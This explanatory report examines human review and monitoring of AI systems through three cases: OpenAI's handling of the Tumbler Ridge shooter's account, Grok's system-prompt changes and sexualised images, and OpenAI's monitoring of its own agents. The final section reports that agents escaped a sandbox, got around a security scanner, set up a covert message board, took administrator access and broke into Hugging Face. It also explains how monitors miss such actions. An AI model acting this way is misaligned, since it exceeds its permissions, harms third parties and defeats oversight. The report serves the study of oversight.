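Tests by outside groups have found gaps in other parts of OpenAI's safeguards. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content through OpenAI's web form. OpenAI did not respond to 19 out of 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT* reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit, found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often warned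 parents late or not at all about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Neither test measured how well reviewers judge threats to other people.

### What happened in Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI explained its decisions in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February 2026. According to O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered both banning it and referring it to police. OpenAI banned the account that month but did not refer it to police because, from what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

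The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on an internal disagreement that O'Leary's letter does not mention. The user had described gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some saw them as a possible sign of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. A company spokeswoman told the newspaper that the user's activity had not met the standard for a referral.

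Survivors who sued OpenAI allege that the company's safety team formally recommended a referral and that leaders vetoed it, with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, in charge of the decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) also quotes Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, as calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon rejected the suggestion that the people making these decisions don't prioritise safety. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't address whether the safety team recommended a referral.

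The user also had another ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but according to O'Leary, the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the account to the police. O'Leary doesn't mention when the user opened the account or what they wrote there.

On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and a member of staff at the local secondary school, before apparently killing herself. At least 25 other people were wounded. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. The Decoder reports that the user had also left signs on the gaming platform Roblox, where she allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall.

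### The decision after detection

In most of the earlier experiments, the reviewer failed to notice an error. At OpenAI, by contrast, the classifier flagged the account, people read the messages, and the company banned the account. But a ban restricts only what someone can do with ChatGPT, so it can't stop them from getting a gun, and this one didn't keep the user off the service.

The threshold for referral may have been a larger problem than any reviewer's judgement. OpenAI's critics describe the missing referral as a bad judgement about a dangerous person, but the attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who judged in June 2025 that violence was not imminent might have been right. A rule that required imminence could then exclude the case even if everybody applied it correctly.

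O'Leary's letter partly supports this reading. She writes that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if it were discovered today. In signal detection terms, the company lowered its criterion. But OpenAI's staff made this assessment after learning what the user had done, and hindsight makes warning signs look clearer.

O'Leary wrote her letter 16 days after the shooting, and she dates the work with outside experts on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter. OpenAI may therefore have begun to loosen its standard before the shooting. If it had applied the new standard to accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have reported this one to the police in time, but O'Leary doesn't mention any such check.

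Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the shooter's messages. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, accused OpenAI of withholding them from the provincial government. The company had shared them with the RCMP. Even the full conversations would not show whether a police visit in the summer of 2025 would have prevented the attack. But the police could have compared OpenAI's information with other reports about the same person, which OpenAI's reviewers normally can't do.

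### What OpenAI has changed

In February, O'Leary promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag violence. Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

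The October announcement added controls on ChatGPT itself. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons, even if a question seems harmless. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which a user keeps returning to violence against others, and OpenAI may suspend the accounts of users who repeatedly do this. These measures may deny help to someone planning an attack, but OpenAI still has to decide whether to tell anyone about that person.

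The number of referrals doesn't show whether those decisions have improved. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and no breakdown by country or type of threat. OpenAI also didn't report how many referrals led to arrests or charges. A rise could mean that OpenAI was reporting more dangerous people, that it was reporting more harmless people, or that more people were using ChatGPT. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing error rates.

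OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. Rijo recounts one in which a Brazilian farmer allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was freed on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested in June, before the quarter that the figure covers. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who objects that investigators received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

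The other link concerned cyberstalking in Florida, apparently the case described in bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report that cites the German newspaper *Bild*. A 25-year-old man had told ChatGPT that he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. An automated system detected the messages, an OpenAI employee reviewed them, and the company alerted the FBI. A court later gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning firearms.

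Both cases show that a referral can reach investigators who are able to act, but neither proves that the man would otherwise have attacked anyone. The successes a company selects also don't show how many of its other reports concerned harmless people.

OpenAI also faced questions at the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in 2024. Brian Fishman, who heads the company's policy on strategic risks, said that experts in the legal team make the judgement calls and that the referral process has improved since Tumbler Ridge, according to *Southport Inquiry*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. The inquiry also heard about a study by the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, in which ChatGPT refused 48% of requests for information on launching attacks, while other models refused 80%. If that result holds up, OpenAI could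 reduce the danger considerably by making ChatGPT refuse more of these requests, whatever it decides about referrals.

### What the lawsuits dispute

British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in California in September 2026. They want the company to pay for a replacement school and the emergency response, change ChatGPT, and hand over the messages. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports 37 earlier US lawsuits over the shooting.

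The province disputes that privacy justified OpenAI's silence. The company already had the user's name, email address and approximate location. Its privacy policy for users outside the EU and the US allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public, but left that choice to OpenAI. A court may therefore have to decide whether a company that finds a possible danger has a duty to report it.

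British Columbia also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the user's violent ideas. The province cites OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour, which included the instruction to "assume best intentions". If the province is right, reviewers were dealing with a danger that ChatGPT had helped to increase. OpenAI had not responded to the complaint when Tom's Hardware reported on it.

In October, eight US states brought a separate case about harm to ChatGPT's users, especially teenagers. They want courts to order changes to the service and impose financial penalties, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

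### The number of people in crisis

Reviewers look for a few dangerous users among a very large number of distressed ones. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Some people may belong to both groups, and the estimates don't cover threats against others.

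If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning, the work would take 100,000 hours a week and require about 2,500 full-time staff. They would also have to read some of the most private messages on the service. OpenAI therefore has to rely mainly on ChatGPT's own response in such cases, although Gizmodo reports that the company has acknowledged that its model's safety performance can degrade during long conversations.

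Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, in what Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* describes as the first known wrongful death suit against an AI company. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody intervened. In its answer to the court, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

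If Raine's parents are right, the process in that case stopped at the automated flag, whereas in the Tumbler Ridge case people discussed what to do. More reviewers might have helped Raine, but they would not by themselves have changed the Tumbler Ridge decision, which managers made after a dozen employees had considered the messages.

### Whether to report more users

The argument for a lower threshold starts from the difference in harm between the two possible mistakes. A needless police visit is frightening and sometimes worse, but a missed attack can kill many people. If *p* is the probability that a user will commit serious violence, *r* the chance that a police report prevents it, and *L* the harm of an attack measured in needless reports, then reporting does more good than harm when

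*p* × *r* × *L* > 1 − *p*

If one attack is as bad as 1,000 needless reports, and the police prevent half of the attacks they hear about in advance, the company should report anyone whose probability of violence is above about 0.2%. About 499 in 500 of the users just above that threshold would never have attacked anyone. People who value human life highly might consider an attack much worse than 1,000 needless reports, which would lower the threshold further.

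Reviewers cannot reliably tell a probability of 0.2% from one of 0.02%, and this difference could multiply the number of reports. They also learn little from experience, because a referred user who never attacks anyone may have been harmless all along or may have been deterred by the police. As in the base-rate calculation at the start, most additional reports would be false alarms. Officers who receive many weak reports may give less attention to the strong ones, which would reduce *r*.

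False reports can also do more harm than the formula allows for. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of hurting their children, which horrify them and which they don't intend to act on. A mother who describes these thoughts to ChatGPT could receive a visit from the police or child protection services. Others who hear of it may stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about similar thoughts. Most of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning pose no threat to others, but they may not know that OpenAI treats self-harm differently. No one knows how many users would stop seeking help, and a company that lowers its threshold should try to measure this.

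Some dangerous users would leave as well. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, told the Southport Inquiry that people can download open-weight models, whose files are public, and remove the safety limits. Nobody flags or reviews conversations with a model running on a private computer. But not everyone switches, since the Tumbler Ridge user went back to ChatGPT after a ban.

The privacy objection is stronger against some changes than others. If OpenAI lowered the threshold for automated flags, its staff would read more private conversations, most of them harmless. If it lowered only the threshold for referrals, staff would read no more than before, but the police would learn about more users. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff had already read the messages and discussed them at length. The user's remaining privacy interest was in keeping the messages from the police,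 which is hard to defend once several trained reviewers suspect a plan to kill people.

That favours a lower reporting threshold for accounts that OpenAI has already banned for apparent attack planning, but not for every violent or despairing message. This would add reports mainly where people have read the whole conversation and found it serious. A separate team could also review each of these bans again after a few weeks and whenever the company changes its criteria. Staff who disagree with a decision not to report could have the right to an independent second opinion. The employees who reportedly wanted to call the police in June 2025 might have used that right.

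## Grok's system prompt and its round-the-clock monitoring team

Elon Musk's company xAI develops and runs Grok, a chatbot that does much of its writing in public. When somebody tags Grok's account in a post on the social network X, the account replies underneath, where anyone can read it. OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, read conversations that only the user has seen. xAI also owns X, so it could change Grok's instructions or switch off the account without asking another company. Grok still published harmful replies or images in three episodes between May 2025 and January 2026, the last two after xAI had promised a round-the-clock monitoring team.

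### One line in every conversation

Grok's system prompt applies to all of its conversations, while a user's wording affects only their own. When an xAI employee saves a new line in the prompt, it affects Grok's later replies on X almost immediately, without retraining. If the line is an instruction to bring up a political topic, Grok may answer a question about a football score and then turn to politics. Deleting the line takes effect just as quickly but doesn't change replies Grok has already posted.

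In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee hadn't asked anyone at the company for confirmation. Users could read the system prompt, and xAI removed the line after several of them pointed it out.

### The replies about South Africa

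Somebody changed the prompt again in the early hours of 14 May 2025. Grok began telling users about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim, even when they had asked about something else. Wiggers (2025) reports in *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* that it replied to "dozens of posts" this way, a rough figure with no stated method. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said only that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

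Users noticed the replies, which continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI then restored the previous version of the prompt. The company called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had bypassed the prompt review process. According to heise online, xAI did not explain how this was possible.

xAI promised extra checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. It also began publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invited the public to comment on every change. Few large AI companies did this at the time, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Finally, it promised a 24-hour monitoring team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems had missed. By xAI's own description, the team was there to speed up the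 response "if all other measures fail".

### The antisemitic replies

Less than two months later, over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Nothing suggests that anyone bypassed a review this time, and although a review process can stop unapproved changes, it can't stop a change that the company wants.

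The *New York Times* tested how such changes affected Grok's answers. The Decoder reports that by 11 July, updates had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, especially those about government and the economy. Most of these shifts came from short instructions. But Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion, so system prompt instructions don't fully control its answers.

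At about 11 pm California time on 7 July, xAI also updated software that prepares material for the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update accidentally brought back instructions xAI no longer used. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that xAI said the update made Grok draw on existing X posts, including extremist ones. Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler".

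xAI blamed the old instructions, while Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The published line may also have contributed, and because the two changes came within days of each other, outsiders can't separate their effects. xAI removed the published permission from the prompt for Grok 3, the model then in use, but the prompt for its successor, Grok 4, allows politically incorrect statements if they are well supported, according to The Decoder. So xAI evidently didn't consider the permission dangerous in itself.

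The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then paused Grok's public replies, though people could still use the chatbot privately. The company later removed the old code and published a new prompt. There seems to be no published count of the antisemitic posts.

xAI's first statement suggests that users noticed the posts before the monitoring team did. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), xAI wrote that it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanked X's millions of users for helping it identify problems quickly. The team may have noticed something too, but 16 hours is a long time for a team that was supposed to be watching overnight.

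### What is known about the monitoring team

xAI's announcement didn't say how many people were on the monitoring team, and no public source seems to establish the team's size, how it chose what to read, whether it could switch Grok off, or which incidents it caught. A week after the July posts, xAI wrote that it had "spotted a couple of issues" with Grok 4, including a habit of searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison records that xAI changed the prompt and said it was "actively monitoring", but xAI didn't say who had found the issues.

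Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, or slightly more than four full-time employees. A team described as 24-hour should therefore have at least that many.

Reports about other teams at Musk's companies suggest that safety staff were scarce. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin found in their *Washington Post* investigation, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That team dealt with major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, and nothing indicates that it was the monitoring team. Wayt reports in *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk's Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok* that X had more than 100 engineers building systems against spam and illegal content before Musk bought the company in 2022. Fewer than 20 were left even before the company laid off half of them.

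### Sexualised images of real people

The third episode began with a feature xAI released deliberately. From 29 December 2025, X users could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a stranger or a celebrity and post the result, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. Many asked it to undress women and children in the photographs or put them in bikinis. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

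Two groups estimated how many sexualised images Grok made. In the *New York Times* analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from a company that collects posts on X. They found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January. They used one AI model to pick out images of women from a set of 525,000 and another to judge which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

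The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. If the same share of all 4.6 million images from those 11 days were sexualised, the total would be about three million.

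CCDH's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, whether or not the person was real or had agreed, so the number of victims is uncertain. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because that count is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. CCDH is not a neutral party, because Musk had sued it over earlier research and lost, though his appeal was pending. But the newspaper's separate analysis also produced a very large figure, though lower than CCDH's.

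On 8 January, X restricted image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, 16 days after the launch, X blocked requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

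### How many images appear before a response

A team that acts after publication can't stop anything that appears before it responds. If outputs appear at a rate of *r* per minute and *t* minutes pass before somebody stops them, the number published is

*N* = *r* × *t*

The time *t* includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH's estimate works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute, including one of a child every 41 seconds.

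| Time until the response | Sexualised images published | Of these, images of children |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,900 | 15 |
| 1 hour | 11,400 | 88 |
| 16 hours (as in July) | 182,400 | 1,400 |
| 11 days | 3 million | 23,000 |

Even a very quick team would have been too late for the first 1,900 images. Deleting them helps, but people may already have saved copies.

The table uses an average rate, but the actual rate rose steeply. Grok produced about 24 images of any kind a minute in the nine days before Musk's posts on 31 December, and about 340 a minute in the nine days after. Stopping the feature on its first day would therefore have let through fewer images than the table's average rate would give, and prevented almost all of the harm.

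Checking every image before publication would have required a large staff. Grok posted about 290 images a minute over the 11 days CCDH studied. If each image took five seconds to review, 24 people would have to work at once, and covering the whole week would take about 100 full-time employees. A classifier could work faster, and false alarms would be less of a problem than usual because so many of the images were sexualised. If the share was 65%, a filter with the 90% catch rate and 1% false alarm rate of the invented example at the start would be right in more than 99% of its flags. But it would still miss 19 sexualised images a minute, or about 27,000 a day. Switching off the editing of real people's photographs would have stopped far more, without anyone having to review images.

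Inattention by the monitoring team can't have been the main problem. Reviewers miss rare faults, but roughly two-thirds of these images were sexualised, so anybody who looked at Grok's account for a minute would probably have seen one.

### Warnings that came before the images

Siddiqui and colleagues report that staff had warned X's management in meetings and messages that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters recognised child abuse images mainly by matching them with known ones, so they wouldn't catch a newly altered photograph. A worker on Grok's image generator said requests to undress people had been common since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In June 2025, a post on X about this behaviour got more than 27 million views.

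X's safety teams and users had noticed the danger months before the feature launched. But the safety teams had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI, and three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving.

xAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate, since daily downloads of the Grok app rose by 72% in the first weeks of January, compared with December. This doesn't prove that the company delayed on purpose. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety problems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). That is a claim in a lawsuit, and no court is known to have ruled on it.

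X placed the responsibility on users. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X's safety account announced in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. People who request a sexual deepfake of a stranger deserve blame, and the threat of a ban may deter some of them. But Grok's own account posted the images, and banning a user leaves the feature available to everyone else.

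Musk said that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok, that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected. CCDH had counted sexualised images of children, not only naked ones, so his statement doesn't contradict its estimate. Hacking is an unlikely explanation for millions of images that people got by asking for a bikini. PPC Land quotes an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls, dated 28 December, but Grok generated the apology, so it isn't evidence that anybody at xAI had noticed the image.

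### Investigations in Britain and the EU

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting users, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. X's managers therefore knew about the complaints at least nine days before the block on images of real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

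Ofcom's investigation into X was still open in October. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some pornography on X had been accessible to users who hadn't proved their age, and that X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has since narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, and had not yet issued provisional findings on these. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

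The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented, but it doesn't identify who tested this or when. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images because the British law doesn't cover that. Images made privately on that service also don't appear on X unless somebody posts them, so the users who raised the alarm in all three episodes can't see them.

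The EU's case against X covers whether the company properly assessed the risks of Grok's features and sent the European Commission a report before deploying them, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December.

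That week, an EU ban took effect on AI tools that create sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said removing such content "after the harm is done" was not nearly enough, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are the best approach when the EU could vigorously enforce its existing rules.

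## AI laboratories watching their own agents in 2026

The users who raised the alarm about Grok could read its replies on X. Outsiders can't see the agents that an AI company tests or uses internally, so the company itself has to notice when one does something wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took nine days to find out.

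### How a developer monitors agents

An agent leaves a record of its actions, such as the commands it runs and the network connections it opens. Ordinary security software can scan this record and raise an alert when, for example, a program starts testing one connection after another. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read this reasoning alongside the record. OpenAI's monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and sabotage, among other things, according to the company's technical report of 26 August 2026. Alerts go to security staff, researchers or the employee using the agent, and somebody then decides whether the agent may continue.

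An agent's written reasoning can reveal what its actions alone don't. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents used access tokens that their owners had left exposed online. A request with a valid token can look legitimate to security software. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent as writing that using a leaked token this way was "arguably unauthorized". A monitor that read this passage would not have had to infer from network traffic whether the agent had permission.

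OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the companies' most capable internal models. It judged that such agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). About two months after the assessment, OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes that nobody had asked them to write.

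### A model that posted its results in public

OpenAI had already seen monitoring succeed and fail on a different project, the limited internal use of a model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the task came from a public contest whose instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and submitted the results on GitHub.

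OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and several later record-breaking entries cited it. The submission did little harm, and some would call it a benefit. But if the model had published a password or a customer's records, an equally quick response would have come too late.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then got around the scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. Its reasoning and its comments to the user openly described the workaround. A monitor that judged one action at a time could still have approved every step.

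OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who then decides whether the alarm was false. Responding to these alerts takes much less attention than approving every command, which programmers do badly. But the user set the task and wants it finished, and may be too ready to let the agent continue.

OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. The post doesn't give the number of cases, the catch rate or the number of alerts. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so this small test can only roughly indicate how much the monitor improved.

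One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. Another was a failed attempt, without a good reason, to access other OpenAI employees' computing resources. OpenAI may have rated such actions partly by their results, but a monitor has to judge an action before its result is known.

OpenAI restored limited access and wrote in a 20 July post that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. A monitor's alerts can't fully support such a claim, because they don't include what the monitor missed. On the day of the post, OpenAI's security staff found the first evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

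### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they used an internal service as an improvised message board and reached the internet through it.

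The table follows OpenAI's technical report, which also covers earlier incidents during training.

| What the agents did | When | Who noticed, and when | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged notes and reached the internet during training | From 12 May (notes) and 26 May (internet) | An internal team at OpenAI, around 26 May | No response described |
| Took administrator control of the internal service | 26 June | A security tool and on-call staff, 27 June | Let the test continue |
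| Overloaded the service until it failed | 4 July | Monitoring systems and security staff, 5 July | Rebuilt the service, resumed tests on 7 July |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 20 July | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test |
| Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | A security tool, 19 July | Stopped the tests and investigated |

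The people who received the May and June warnings did not stop the agents. On 27 June, staff traced the suspicious activity to the message board and the ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. When the service failed a week later, the leaders of the response did not know about the board or did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these warnings as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

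The staff on duty in June may have thought they were looking at normal behaviour. Agents in ExploitGym are meant to attack software, so a security tool should detect signs of an attack during the test. The staff identified the source correctly but still had to judge whether the agents had gone beyond their task. OpenAI had no clear rule for this and has since begun writing one. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, when fewer specialists are usually available to ask, although OpenAI doesn't name this as a cause.

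On 5 July, staff responded quickly and thoroughly by ordinary security standards. They found the intrusion, took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. This also happened to wipe the message board. But staff had treated the problem as a fault in one service. The agents that had exploited it went back to work on 7 July with the same incentives and were on the internet again the next day.

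The delay since May also meant that the agents that rebuilt the board in July ran on a model that had been in training while the first board existed. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for successful attempts, which makes whatever it did in those attempts more likely in future. OpenAI found that some agents had received such rewards after cheating or using unofficial channels, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. If a monitor catches bad behaviour only late in a training run, the model may therefore have already learned it.

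### Nine days without knowing

METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the attack independently. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, an average of more than 500 an hour. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. A person who spent ten seconds on each message or file could have read only 360 an hour, even without looking at anything the agents did elsewhere.

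According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. They went from a single machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. METR's researchers found that activity declined after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they could not establish why so many ended at about the same time. Neither account suggests that anyone at OpenAI deliberately stopped the attack.

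Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and said publicly on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out, but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports.

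OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual requests involving OpenAI's systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face about these credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

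The 19 July alert worked for OpenAI's own cluster, since it came the same day the agents gained full control there. It led OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face only indirectly. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might not have learned of its part in that attack until Hugging Face traced the server.

### Whether a monitor would have prevented the breach

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents often described plainly what they were doing. A day would have been enough time to stop the test.

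A large group of agents gives a monitor many chances to detect misconduct. METR found that more than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of the first message. If a monitor's misses were independent, one that detected misconduct in only 10% of agents would have had a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one of them. A monitor that detected it in only 1% would have had about a 40% chance at that point and would almost certainly have flagged some of the 1,200 later on. But the misses would be correlated, because the agents ran mostly on one model and used similar language, so a monitor that missed misconduct in one agent might miss it in many.

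OpenAI's claim has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI made the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour after investigating this incident, so the monitor had an advantage in the retrospective test that it won't have against a new kind of misconduct. Second, an alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and the staff on duty on 27 June let the test continue even though they had an alert and knew about the message board.

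OpenAI's account of the incident doesn't include a false alarm rate. METR reports that the company launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Suppose a monitor checks 20,000 harmless runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of them. Staff would receive 100 alerts and, at half an hour each, spend 50 hours finding nothing. After a few weeks of this, they might expect the next alert to be false too, like the radiologists who missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Grouping alerts from the same test would reduce the work, and a cluster of alerts would be a better sign of a coordinated attack than a single alert.

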